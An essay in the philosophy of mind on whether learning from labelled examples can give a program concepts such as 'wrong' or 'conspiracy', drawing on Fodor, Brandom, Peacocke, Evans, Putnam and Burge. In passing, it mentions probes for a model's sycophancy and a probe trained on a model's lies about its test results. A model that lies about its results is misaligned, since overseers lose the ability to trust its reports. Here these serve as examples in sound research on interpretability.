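# Whether learning from labelled examples can give a system normative or conspiratorial concepts

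## Labelled examples, classifiers and concepts

Supervised learning is a family of methods for building programs from labelled examples. A labelled example is an input paired with an answer assigned by a person or procedure, such as an e-mail marked "spam" or a short story marked "wrong". With enough examples, a program can learn to label new cases much as people do. Engineers have built such programs to predict which acts people will condemn, flag conspiracy theories online and detect deception by other AI systems.

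Researchers still disagree about whether a program of this kind has the concept of a wrong act or a conspiracy, or has no concept and only applies the word in roughly the right places. They also disagree about how anyone would tell. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, says that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to what people mean by "concept".

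### How a program learns from labels

People classify things when they recognise a face, sort mail or grade homework (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A classifier is a learned function that does this by calculation, assigning each input one of a fixed set of labels. A training procedure sets the function's adjustable numbers, which are called parameters.

EPFL's *Supervised learning as loss minimization*, a university course page, has an example small enough to do by hand. The answers in it are numbers instead of words, but the procedure is the same. There are three labelled examples: an input of 0 with the answer −1, an input of 2 with the answer 4, and a second input of 2 with the answer 3. The function is a straight line, f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x, so it has two parameters. The error measure, or loss, is the squared gap between the line's output and the given answer.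 With both parameters at zero the squared errors are 1, 16 and 9, which add up to 26. Moving the parameters to θ₀ = −1 and θ₁ = 2.25 brings the total down to 0.5, and no other line does better. The last bit of error cannot go away, because the same input carries two different answers and the line has to run between them. (Two people who label the same story differently create the same problem.)

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021), a book about whether the outputs of AI systems have meaning, describes the process at a more realistic size, using an invented credit-scoring program called SmartCredit. SmartCredit is a neural network with ten layers of 128 simple units and about 150,000 weighted connections between them. Its input is a long list of numbers that record a person's age, income, bank balances and social media activity. The labelled examples are millions of old cases,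 each with the score that a human credit assessor gave. For each case, the network produces a score, and the training procedure measures how far it is from the assessor's, works out which small changes to the weights would have reduced the gap, and makes them before going on to the next case. Nothing about the network is specific to credit before training, and Cappelen and Dever point out that other examples could have turned the same network into a program for guessing people's political affiliation or favourite films.

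Low error on the training examples is weak evidence of anything, since a program that merely stored them would make no errors at all. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples back. Teaching notes from the University of Cambridge give the usual measure, the average loss on those held-out cases:

holdout loss = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

Here n is the number of held-out examples, yᵢ is the true label of example i, f(xᵢ; θ) is the program's prediction for it, and L is the developers' chosen measure of error. This test is limited because held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine understanding* that many newer tests deliberately use examples from other sources, and that researchers often treat failure on these tests as a failure to understand, for instance when a program misclassifies a familiar object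 seen from an unusual angle.

### Three systems, and what the labels do in each

The simplest case is a small text classifier trained from scratch. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) teaches a version that reduces a document to a count of its words. Each label has a weight for each word. The program multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results for each label, and picks the label with the highest total. Suppose training has given "stole" a weight of 2 towards "wrong", "helped" a weight of 1.5 towards "not wrong", and every other word a weight of zero. The program then labels both "I stole her bike and then helped her look for it" and "I helped her find the man who stole her bike" as wrong, by 2 to 1.5. More weights and more examples would improve on this, but whatever such a classifier has comes from the labelled examples and its designer's decision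 to count words.

A fine-tuned language model, by contrast, has already been through pretraining, in which its developers train it to predict the next word across large amounts of text. Pretraining needs no labels, because the right answer is the next word of the text. The developers then train the model on a smaller set of labelled examples, say ten thousand stories marked "wrong" or "not wrong", starting from the parameters that pretraining produced. By then the training text has included many sentences in which people accuse one another, make excuses and speculate about plots. If the finished model has a concept of wrongness, the labels may have supplied it, or they may only have attached an output to a concept the model already had.

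A probe is a small classifier whose input is the internal activity of another model. To train one, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), researchers run samples labelled for some property through the model, record the activity in one of its layers, and train the probe to predict each label from that activity. Many probes are linear, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as Wh + b, where h is the list of recorded numbers and training sets W and b. High accuracy suggests that the activity contains information about the property, but does not show that the model uses it. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, also warns that the accuracy may come from a spurious correlation.

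Stronger evidence comes from altering the activity and observing what changes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained a probe to tell from the network's activity whether a black tile was on square e4. When they altered the activity to match a white tile on that square, the network's moves changed accordingly, so the network did use the information. However, the labels trained only the probe, so if there is a concept, it belongs to the network, and the labels just helped the researchers find it.

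### Sorting things and having the concept

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and regard this as relatively uncontroversial. The thoughts that birds fly and that birds have feathers both contain the concept *bird*. Sorting is one of several uses of a concept. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, gives the example of *sport*. Someone who sees people running around in a field may apply the concept to what they are doing, but can also use it with no game in view, to wonder which sport to play this week, to recall that ultimate frisbee is easy to take up, or to imagine how playing would feel.

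A concept also has an extension, the set of things it correctly applies to. The extension of *human* includes Socrates and Caesar. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, contrasts the extension with the properties that define the concept on the traditional view, such as being rational and walking on two legs. Two different concepts can share an extension. Fodor (2004), in *Having Concepts*, imagines that dogs are Granny's favourite animals. Any procedure that sorts dogs from everything else then also sorts out Granny's favourite animals, yet a person could think about Granny's favourites without thinking of them as dogs. For Fodor, having the concept *dog* is being able to think about dogs "as such", and doesn't include being able to sort them. Philosophers who identify concepts with abilities disagree. Margolis and Laurence report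 that, on this view, having the concept *cat* might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about them.

People sometimes sort things without using a concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives speech sounds as an example. English speakers hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/ without needing a concept of either sound.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, gives a simple mechanical case: a drinks machine built in the United States to take quarters. A quarter puts the mechanism into a state Dennett names Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put it into Q. If someone ships the machine to Panama, quarter-balboas do too, because American mints struck Panama's coins of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock. The owner in Panama wants balboas, so a US quarter counts as a slug there.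 The mechanism is the same in both countries. Whether it is right or mistaken to enter Q when given a quarter depends only on the purposes of the people who build, own and use the machine.

Few people would say that the coin slot has the concept of a quarter. The mechanism does nothing with Q except accept the coin, and it cannot treat a good enough slug as a slug. Dennett, however, does not think this makes the machine deeply different from people. He applies the same rules of interpretation to both, and denies that there is any further fact about what people's states really mean. If he is right, the difference between people and coin slots is one of degree, and a classifier could fall almost anywhere in between.

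A classifier's label depends on people in much the same way. Chen and colleagues mention an image classifier that outputs "class 949" for certain pictures. The number is connected with strawberries only through the training pictures, which showed strawberries, and the people who labelled them.

Doing the same task as a human is at most evidence of having the same concept, and how good the evidence is depends on what else could have produced the performance. The coin slot, for example, does part of a shopkeeper's job with none of the shopkeeper's thoughts. This weakens an argument that *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) attributes to much of the machine learning community, and doubts. The argument is that neural networks must have developed the same concepts as humans, because they now do tasks that only humans could do before, and humans rely on concepts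 to do them.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 per cent. Someone who thinks understanding consists in performance on the test should rank LOOK-UP higher, but someone who treats performance as a sign of what goes on inside may well prefer EQUATION, because it captures how distance depends on time. A better test would narrow the disagreement, because LOOK-UP fails on any time missing from its table. The same choice arises in interpreting an accuracy score for a classifier of wrong acts, but there it is usually much less clear what a better test would be.

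Researchers can also misinterpret what a probe detects. Chalmers discusses a feature that researchers found inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and named "sycophancy" because it is active when the model is being sycophantic. He notes that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, a probe that detects when a model is deceiving someone might be responding to the act of deceiving rather than to any thought about deception.

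### Normative and conspiratorial concepts

A normative concept, such as *wrong*, *good* or *cruel*, is one that people use to evaluate things or to say what ought to be done. The judgement that it would be wrong to break a promise bears directly on whether to break it, whereas the judgement that a coin is a quarter has little bearing on what to do unless someone has a relevant aim, such as buying a drink. *Cruel* is more descriptive than *wrong*, because calling a remark cruel both evaluates it and conveys something about the suffering involved.

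A conspiratorial concept is one whose correct application depends on hidden, coordinated intentions, as with *conspiracy*, *collusion* and *cover-up*. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road raise their prices on the same morning. This is collusion if the owners secretly agreed to do it, but not if each was responding to a rise in the wholesale price, and the price signs look the same either way. The concept of a quarter is somewhat similar, because a disc is a quarter by virtue of where it came from, and a good counterfeit matches it on everything a coin slot measures. The label "conspiracy theory" is different. It applies to claims or explanations, often as a criticism, and a program that flags conspiracy theories may not be good at finding conspiracies.

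### What would count as a yes or a no

Cappelen and Dever ask whether legal software that displays the word "guilty" is really tracking guilt. One can ask the same about software that displays "wrong" or "conspiracy".

The question is whether a system that lacks the concept of wrongness, or of conspiracy, can acquire it by training on labelled examples. A system with the concept of wrongness would have a state that is about wrongness. It would be making an error if it marked a harmless act "wrong", even if every labeller would have marked the act the same way. It would also have to be able to use that state in other thoughts, not just to produce the label. How much of this is necessary depends on what it takes to possess a concept, which is disputed.

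The answer is no if no number of labelled examples can give a system these concepts, even when its results closely match human judgement. That could be because the examples fit more than one concept, or because having the concept requires something that labels do not supply. The answer might also be yes for normative concepts and no for conspiratorial ones, or the reverse.

A perfect score on held-out cases would show that a system had learned the concept from labelled examples only if having a concept requires nothing more than sorting cases correctly. Finding that a language model had the concept before fine-tuning would show that a machine can have it, but not that labelled examples can provide it.

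Whether a machine has concepts is a different question from whether it is conscious, but the two are hard to separate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts as elements of deliberate conscious thoughts, and Shea's book is about conscious deliberation. Taken strictly, such a definition means that a machine that is not conscious has no concepts, whatever its training. But according to both sources, concepts may also play a role in non-conscious processing, so it seems reasonable to leave "conscious" out of the definition. Cappelen and Dever set consciousness aside and ask only what a system's outputs are about. Chalmers suggests speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind, so that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

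Some concepts may still require experience. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree about whether understanding in general requires consciousness, and they cite an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner. A mother who says that her daughter, aged 13, has no idea what love is means that the girl has not experienced it, and a dictionary would not help. If *cruel* or *wrong* is like *love* in this respect, then having that concept requires consciousness, but this would need a separate argument.

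## Accounts of concept possession

According to Fodor, most English-speaking philosophers of the twentieth century took having a concept to be a kind of knowledge, usually know-how, and they were all wrong. Behaviourists such as Skinner wanted to describe this know-how purely in terms of behaviour, while Wittgenstein and Davidson did not, but Fodor treats these as versions of the same view. The know-how is an ability to sort things, an ability to draw inferences, or both. The difference matters for classifiers because training on labelled examples is training in sorting.

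### Sorting things correctly

On the discrimination account, a thinker has the concept C if and only if the thinker can reliably tell Cs from other things. Taken literally, this condition is too strong. Some dogs died long ago without leaving a trace, and others might look so much like cats that no human could tell the difference, so Fodor remarks that only God would have the concept *dog*. The account must therefore require only that a thinker can pick out good examples of Cs in favourable conditions. It also suits some concepts better than others, and it fits *and* poorly because people don't recognise *and* by looking.

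The account's main attraction is that anyone can test it, and Fodor complains that cognitive psychologists rely on the test without comment. It also needs no assumptions about what goes on inside the thinker, which makes it easier to apply to machines. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, adopts a deliberately undemanding criterion of this kind, which requires abilities but not consciousness or mental states. Activation patterns in a network's hidden or output layers show that it has a concept's extension. The network has some of the concept's meaning if it also represents some inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs.

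Räz thinks networks do learn relations of this sort. One network trained to label scenes such as airfields and hangars seems to have developed an aeroplane detector, although "aeroplane" was not one of its training labels. The evidence is that the detector was most active in the parts of the pictures that show planes. But the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane.

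By the discrimination standard, a system has the concept of wrongness to the extent that it classifies cases correctly. A classifier that counts words does this poorly, since it confuses thieves with people who help to find them. A fine-tuned language model that labelled stories as well as people do would have the concept, whether its accuracy came from the labels or from pretraining. The standard is harder to apply to a probe, because the language model produces the activity and the probe classifies it. Chen and colleagues recommend first settling which system a claim is about, since a combination of systems may understand something that none of its parts does. By Räz's criterion, the language model would have the concept, because activation patterns in a hidden layer are enough, even if the model makes no use of them.

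Some people will take such easy success as a reason to reject the account. Augello, Gaglio and colleagues (2018), in *Concepts, Proto-Concepts, and Shades of Reasoning in Neural Networks*, describe someone who starts with a shark and a mullet and counts anything that lives in water and has fins or scales as a fish, including whales. They call the basis of this classification a proto-concept because it relies on resemblance to a few examples, and keep the word "concept" for classifications based on a property every member shares. Newly hatched goslings that follow the zoologist Konrad Lorenz as if he were their parent also classify by example, without reasoning. Augello and colleagues hold that neural networks can do the same without understanding or representing anything. If so, either there is more to a proto-concept than making the right distinctions, or the traditional picture of the mind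 has to change. Their case is incomplete because they assume without testing that the networks represent nothing, but a defender of the discrimination account should still be happy to accept that the traditional picture has to change.

Fodor's objection is harder to answer. Suppose that dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has the concept *barker* but not the concept *dog* can then sort dogs perfectly. We could distinguish these two concepts by asking how the person would sort a dog that could not bark, or a cat that could, but some concepts apply to the same things in every possible case. Every possible triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and every such figure is a triangle, yet a person could sort triangles by counting angles without ever having thought about sides. No further test case would reveal which concept the person was using. Fodor argues that the sorting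 displays the concept *triangle* only if the person sorted according to *triangle*, which requires already having the concept. The repaired condition is therefore circular.

Anyone who holds that people who sort alike in every possible case have the same concept must deny that someone could wonder whether all three-sided figures are triangles, though schoolchildren presumably can. If Fodor is right, even a classifier that matched the extension of *wrong* in every possible case might not have the concept. Real classifiers first face the barker problem, in which two concepts agree on the actual cases but differ on other possible ones.

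### Inferences and commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any human observer. But it does not treat what it says as a reason to think that the thing is coloured or that it is not green, and hearing that something is scarlet gives it no reason to call the thing red. Brandom concludes that the parrot makes the right noise without applying the concept. He builds on Wilfrid Sellars, who argued that knowing something involves being able to justify what one says.

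On the inferential account, having a concept means mastering enough of its role in reasoning: what entitles someone to apply it, what follows from applying it, and what applying it rules out. Brandom gives this account a social form. A person who calls something red takes on a commitment that other people can challenge, and they can hold the speaker to its consequences. Someone who accuses two petrol stations of collusion is committed to the claim that the two had an agreement, and should withdraw the accusation on learning that the owners have never been in contact.

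This account explains what the parrot and the coin slot lack, and it also covers concepts that nobody could acquire by looking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that perception does not directly ground concepts such as *justice*, *prime number* and *quark* in humans either. The meaning of such a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a system can learn from text.

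The word-counting classifier is more or less a parrot. It infers nothing from "wrong", because the label is the last thing it computes, though its step from "stole" to "wrong" may look like an inference. A fine-tuned language model may do much better. If it can still answer questions, one can ask it whether the act it marked "wrong" was permissible, or whether the act would still have been wrong if the owner had lent out the bicycle. If its developers have restricted its output to two labels, the relevant connections may survive inside the model, but nobody can check them by asking. The probe draws no inferences, so on this account its accuracy matters only as evidence of some state of the larger model that does play a part in inference.

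There is good evidence that language models can handle the inferential role of some concepts. In the four experiments of *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), language models learned logical concepts similar to people's and used them to form and revise hypotheses about hidden rules. The models matched how people learn such rules more closely than symbolic programs with built-in logical operations did. Logic is a favourable case, though, because a concept like *and* arguably consists only of its inferential role.

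It is less clear whether a language model undertakes commitments. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, mention a view on which a concept user need only be open to assessment by others, who can call an application correct or incorrect. They think language models plausibly meet this condition, both in training and in use. The word-counting classifier meets it too, since people mark its answers as right or wrong. Brandom also requires speakers to keep track of what they and others are committed to. A model that takes back "wrong" once a user mentions the loan, and also takes back the demand for an apology, at least behaves like someone who is keeping track. There is little opportunity for this when a model labels ten thousand stories, each without access to the others.

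A system may also fall between the parrot and the full concept user. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, by Timo Freiesleben, describes Florian Boge's proposal that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which take over a concept's inferential role in certain contexts but do not capture what it means or how it relates to other concepts.

The inferential account has to specify which inferences a thinker must accept to have a concept. Fodor considers two answers and objects to both. If the thinker must accept all of them, hardly anyone shares a concept with anyone else, since nearly everyone has some eccentric beliefs about almost any subject. Two people who argue about whether it is wrong to lie to a murderer would not be disagreeing, because each would mean something different by "wrong". If the thinker must accept only some of them, there has to be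 a principled distinction between the inferences that belong to a concept and those that merely reflect beliefs about the things it applies to. From the premise that an old woman swallowed a tree, it follows that she swallowed something vegetable. Given the facts about trees, it also follows that she swallowed something that would be over an inch tall if it were adult. Perhaps only the first inference belongs to *tree*, but Fodor thinks nobody has explained what would make that so.

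There may be no clear line between the inferences someone must accept to have a concept and those that only reflect their opinions. This may worry only philosophers when it comes to people, who have plenty of other reasons to think they share concepts, but it is a practical problem for a language model. Suppose a model agrees with people about most of what follows from an act's being wrong but differs on a few points. Without such a line, there seems to be no fact about whether the model has the human concept and some odd opinions, or a slightly different concept.

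### Peacocke's possession conditions

Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), tries to draw the line one concept at a time. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, a long review of the book, sets out the form that every account of a concept should take. Slightly simplified, it is:

F = the one concept C such that, necessarily, a thinker possesses C if and only if the thinker meets condition A(C)

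Here F is the concept to be explained, C is a placeholder, and A is the condition that the account must spell out. The condition must not attribute to the thinker any thoughts that contain F, because that would assume what it is meant to explain. But it may mention the things that F applies to. For example, a condition for *red* can require that the thinker be disposed to judge "that is C" on seeing something red, because this uses the colour to describe the circumstances and does not assume that the thinker has the concept *red*.

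Peacocke's simplest example is conjunction, the concept that the word "and" expresses. A thinker has it if there is exactly one concept C for which the thinker finds these steps "primitively compelling", and does so because of their form:

from p and q taken separately, infer p C q

from p C q, infer p

from p C q, infer q

A thinker finds a step primitively compelling when they find it compelling, have not derived it from anything else, and can have the concept without treating the step's correctness as depending on anything else.

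The steps also determine what the concept refers to. Peacocke assigns it whatever makes the steps preserve truth. The first step requires p C q to be true when p and q are both true. The second and third require it to be false when either is false, since otherwise they could lead from a true premise to a false conclusion. Only the truth table for "and" meets these requirements. In general, a concept refers to whatever makes the practices named in its possession condition correct.

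This improves on sorting. It can even distinguish *triangle* from *three-sided figure*, since Peacocke counts two concepts as different if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. It is uninformative to think that triangles are triangles, but it could be informative to think that triangles are three-sided figures.

To apply the account to the three systems, someone would first have to write the condition for *wrong* or *conspiracy*, and conditions for normative words like "ought" may have to mention decisions as well as beliefs. But the rule about reference already causes difficulty for the word-counting classifier. If the practice to be made correct is its whole habit of labelling, then "wrong" in its output refers to texts in which the weights for "wrong" add up to more than the weights for "not wrong", and the classifier never makes a mistake.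 To allow for mistakes, the condition has to pick out a core of basic steps and leave the rest open to correction. The core is obvious for conjunction, but none of a classifier's weights is more basic than the others. A fine-tuned language model might have something like a core, for instance if it always moved from "the act was wrong" to "there was a reason not to do it", however unusual its verdicts on particular acts. A probe could help show whether the model took that step because of the step's form or because the sentence was familiar from training. The probe itself takes only one step, from the model's activity to a label.

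Ludwig doubts that the scheme can work for many concepts. The scheme requires that, given the roles of a thinker's concepts, only one assignment of references makes the thinker rational. He finds this extremely implausible and says that Peacocke offers no argument for it. He also suspects that the account of conjunction is circular. Finding an inference compelling because of its form seems to involve recognising the form, and a thinker would already need some concept of two contents joined by a connective to do that.

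Fodor presses the same point harder, arguing that Peacocke needs the clause about form because without it someone could count as having the concept of conjunction while accepting the right inferences only by reflex or as a symptom of a disease. But if "form" means logical form, recognizing that a premise has the form of a conjunction already requires the concept of conjunction. If it means syntax, the pattern of the symbols, it doesn't explain why the inference from "p and q" to p is valid, which depends on what "and" means.

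One could reply that a mechanism can respond to a form without recognising it, just as a pocket calculator carries digits correctly without having the concept of carrying. That would remove the circularity, but Ludwig responds that without recognition, it is unclear what it means to find an inference compelling. This is also unclear for a neural network, which produces conclusions whether or not it finds anything compelling.

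### The generality constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a requirement that many philosophers accept in some form. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. If someone can think that the landlord is cruel and that the teacher is late, but cannot think that the teacher is cruel, then their thought about the landlord does not contain a general concept of cruelty. The requirement states only a necessary condition for having a concept. Peacocke's version, as Ludwig reports it, applies only to objects of which the concept is either true or false, so having the concept of cruelty may not require being able to think that the number seven is cruel.

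Peacocke argues that a thinker who possesses the concept F and has a way of thinking about b, an object in the relevant range, can think that b is F. On his account, possessing F means knowing what it is for any object in that range to be F, including objects the thinker has not met. The thinker therefore knows what it would be for b to be F, and this knowledge is enough to have the thought. Ludwig notes that the argument does not depend on finding non-circular possession conditions, so the failure of the rest of Peacocke's programme would not undermine it.

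The word-counting classifier does badly by this standard. "Ann robbed Bob" and "Bob robbed Ann" contain the same words the same number of times, so the program receives the same input for both and cannot represent one without the other. It also cannot use *wrong* inside a larger thought, such as the thought that if borrowing the bicycle was wrong, then returning it was not. It can only apply one pair of labels, so its ability to label any text "wrong", including a shopping list, shows less generality than it may seem to.

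Language models clearly recombine words, and the logical experiments suggest that this often involves more than words. It is less obvious what inside them corresponds to a recombined thought. Beckmann and Queloz explain a common hypothesis that a network represents a feature as a direction in the space of its possible activity. A description of the Matterhorn as a tall, symmetric, pyramidal peak could move the activity along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and peaks at once. This combines several features, but the constraint also requires attaching each feature to the right thing. A tall man beside a short woman involves the same features as a short man beside a tall woman. A language model that correctly answers questions about such scenes must distinguish them somehow, and a list of active features would not show how.

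The constraint also suggests a check on probes. Researchers who have trained a probe on a model's lies about its test results could try it on lies about other matters, lies by other speakers, and sentences that deny or suppose that someone lied. If the probe responds only to lies like those it was trained on, it has probably not found a general concept of deception. If it responds to all of these cases, shared vocabulary could still be the reason.

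Philosophers dispute how much recombination to require. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version of the requirement and offers a new argument for a weaker one. If only a weaker version is true, a few odd gaps in what a model can combine would not show that it lacks a concept. Successful recombination also proves little by itself, because a program that filled in "__ is __" from two lists of words would produce every combination without understanding any of them.

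### Fodor's alternative

Fodor thinks these accounts get the order of explanation backwards. On his view, having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as such, and people can sort dogs and draw conclusions about them because they already have this ability.

Fodor's best argument concerns the way concepts combine. His example is an imaginary bird called the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, but the best way to recognise this bird might be by a song that only it sings after dark. Being good at spotting blue things, birds and night-fliers would therefore not make anyone good at spotting night-flying bluebirds. Yet anyone who has the separate concepts can put them together and think about the bird. This would be hard to explain if concepts were abilities to recognise things, but it is to be expected if they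 are parts from which people build thoughts.

Suppose one classifier detects agreements and another detects secrets. The first may have learned to look for signatures, handshakes and joint announcements, which a secret agreement lacks. Running both classifiers on the same evidence would then miss most conspiracies. By contrast, a person who understands "secret" and "agreement" needs no further training to understand "secret agreement", though they might need a lot of training to find one.

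Colin McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, replies that being able to think about Cs is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the concept. It is not necessary, because someone with brain damage might keep the concept but lose the ability to think with it, just as a memory can survive when its owner can no longer retrieve it. It is not sufficient, because the ability might have another source, as when God enables someone to think about Cs whenever the need arises without supplying the concept. Fodor could specify that the thinking must involve the concept, but then his definition would be circular too. McGinn prefers to say that a concept is a mental representation and that the ability to think normally results from having it.

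The example of God is rather strained, and McGinn's own proposal still locates the concept in something inside the thinker. A more serious drawback of Fodor's view, at least for anyone assessing a machine, is that it provides no test for whether the machine has a concept. He admits that he has not established an alternative theory. On his view, a high score or a good record of inferences is at most evidence that the machine has the concept.

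He suggests in a footnote that sorting things by a criterion means that a representation of that criterion plays the right kind of causal role in the sorting. The word-counting classifier represents how often "stole" occurs and adds up some weights, but it has nothing that looks like a representation of wrongness as such. Whether a fine-tuned language model sorts by wrongness depends on whether it has an internal state that is about wrongness, and not just about what labellers tend to condemn, and whether that state causes the label. A successful probe would make it more likely that some such state exists, but would not settle what the state is about.

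### Looking for concepts inside networks

Researchers can investigate causal roles of this kind. Freiesleben proposes that a part of a model represents a learned concept if the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept, and if removing or altering the part eliminates or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. The first condition resembles the discrimination account. The second requires less than the inferential account does, because a role in one prediction task may not be a role in reasoning.

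Freiesleben considers the evidence that networks learn human concepts mixed. Developers can reuse parts of a network trained for one task in another, which would not work if the network had learned only the quirks of its original examples. Experiments that shift a network's activity in the direction associated with a concept suggest that some image classifiers use the colour red to identify fire engines. But adding noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Well-trained networks also rely on patterns that predict the label but that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

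He is much more sceptical of the idea that each concept has its own unit, or artificial neuron. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from Bau and colleagues' (2017) network dissection method. They measured the overlap between the region of a picture that activates a unit and the region people had marked as showing a concept, as a share of the total area the two regions cover. The overlap was only about 30 per cent even in their best examples, and they counted a unit as a detector if it reached 4 per cent. In one network, up to 37 units qualified as detectors for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Other researchers found that training a network to have less selective units could even improve its performance. Networks may therefore learn human concepts without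 storing them in single units.

This is no objection to saying that networks have concepts, since none of the accounts above requires a concept to have its own neuron. Beckmann and Queloz explain why features might be expected to share neurons. Features represented by directions nearly at right angles interfere little with each other, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, provided that few features are active at once, and each neuron will help represent many features.

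Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it was most strongly active only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also require a difference between correct and incorrect use, and they report an argument that training can supply one. On this argument, if training has selected a state because it helps the model by tracking the bridge, then tracking the bridge is the state's function, and activity in response to something else is an error. They call the result a functional analogue of conceptual understanding.

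This is much stronger evidence than a probe can provide. Still, ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment shows that the feature can drive the model's answers but is weaker evidence of what the feature ordinarily does. A bridge is also an easy case, because it has a name, a location and a distinctive colour, and no one has to decide whether having the concept includes disapproving of it.

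*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* recommends that tests from the outside use the methods scientists have developed for animals, infants, and patients with language impaired by brain injury. These methods are attractive because they do not rely on fluent speech, which language models have in abundance. They need some care, however, because a task designed for infants rules out only the ways an infant might succeed without the concept, and a model trained on much of what people have written may succeed in ways that no infant could.

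Chen and colleagues advise researchers to say in advance which account of understanding they are using and to choose evidence that suits it. Someone who holds the discrimination account can rely on a good enough set of test cases, while a follower of Fodor has to examine the system's internal workings. They also mention the philosopher James Woodward's idea that understanding how things depend on one another means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For *wrong*, a tester could change one fact in a story, such as whether the owner had agreed to lend the bicycle, and see whether the model's verdict changes along with its reasons and its conclusions about blame. A model that only repeated learned phrases would fail this test even if it got the verdict right.

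Finally, some accounts of understanding also require a system to have acquired its abilities through the right sort of causal connection with the thing it understands. A text classifier is trained only on people's texts and labels and has no direct contact with thefts or cover-ups.

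## Meaning borrowed from a language community

People can think about many things they have never encountered. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the examples of the mathematician Peano and the Andromeda galaxy, which people can refer to because their community has a history of using these names. If a machine can likewise acquire a concept by using a word that already has a meaning, it can have the concepts of theft and cover-up without encountering either. It may not need to understand them well, so this argument that a system can learn such concepts avoids much of the dispute about which inferences a thinker must accept and what it takes to think about something as such.

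### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), admits he cannot tell an elm from a beech. He knows that elms are common deciduous trees, but nothing that distinguishes them from beeches. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, so he would be mistaken if he called a beech an elm. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where people have swapped the two words, to show that nothing in his head explains this. An exact duplicate of Putnam lives there, with the same sensations and the same sentences running through his mind, but he means beech when he says "elm".

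Putnam's explanation is that communities divide linguistic labour just as they divide other work. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether the metal is gold. The wearers don't need to know the test to use the word "gold", because they can rely on those who do. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. He gives "chair" as an exception.

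Putnam's elm case is about words. He says his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, so in his terms he refers to elms without having a separate concept of them. Burge (1979) extends the point to thoughts in *Individualism and the mental*. In his example, a man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, including that arthritis is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

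Burge then imagines the man living the same life, down to his physical states and the sounds he hears, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments like the one in his thigh. There the word does not mean arthritis, and the man has no thoughts about arthritis. His thoughts differ between the two situations, even though everything about him considered in isolation is the same. So in the actual situation he has the concept *arthritis*, despite misunderstanding it, partly because of how other people use the word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, many philosophers rejected this conclusion at first, but few still did by the early twenty-first century.

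The man in Burge's story, however, is a competent speaker who already knows a fair amount about arthritis and accepts correction. *Individualism and Interpretation* describes someone who keeps calling stools "chairs" even after others have pointed out that the word doesn't mean that. This person just means something different by "chair", and it would be perverse to say that they falsely believe stools to be chairs.

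### Butlin's argument for chatbots

Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, applies this view, known as social externalism, to machines that interact with the world only through text. The main example is a medical chatbot that receives messages such as "I have a rash" and recommends what to do. Butlin starts from the premise that the chatbot needs a concept that refers to rashes in order to understand the word "rash". It must therefore be able to represent rashes in a form that it can recombine with other representations, as Evans's generality constraint requires.

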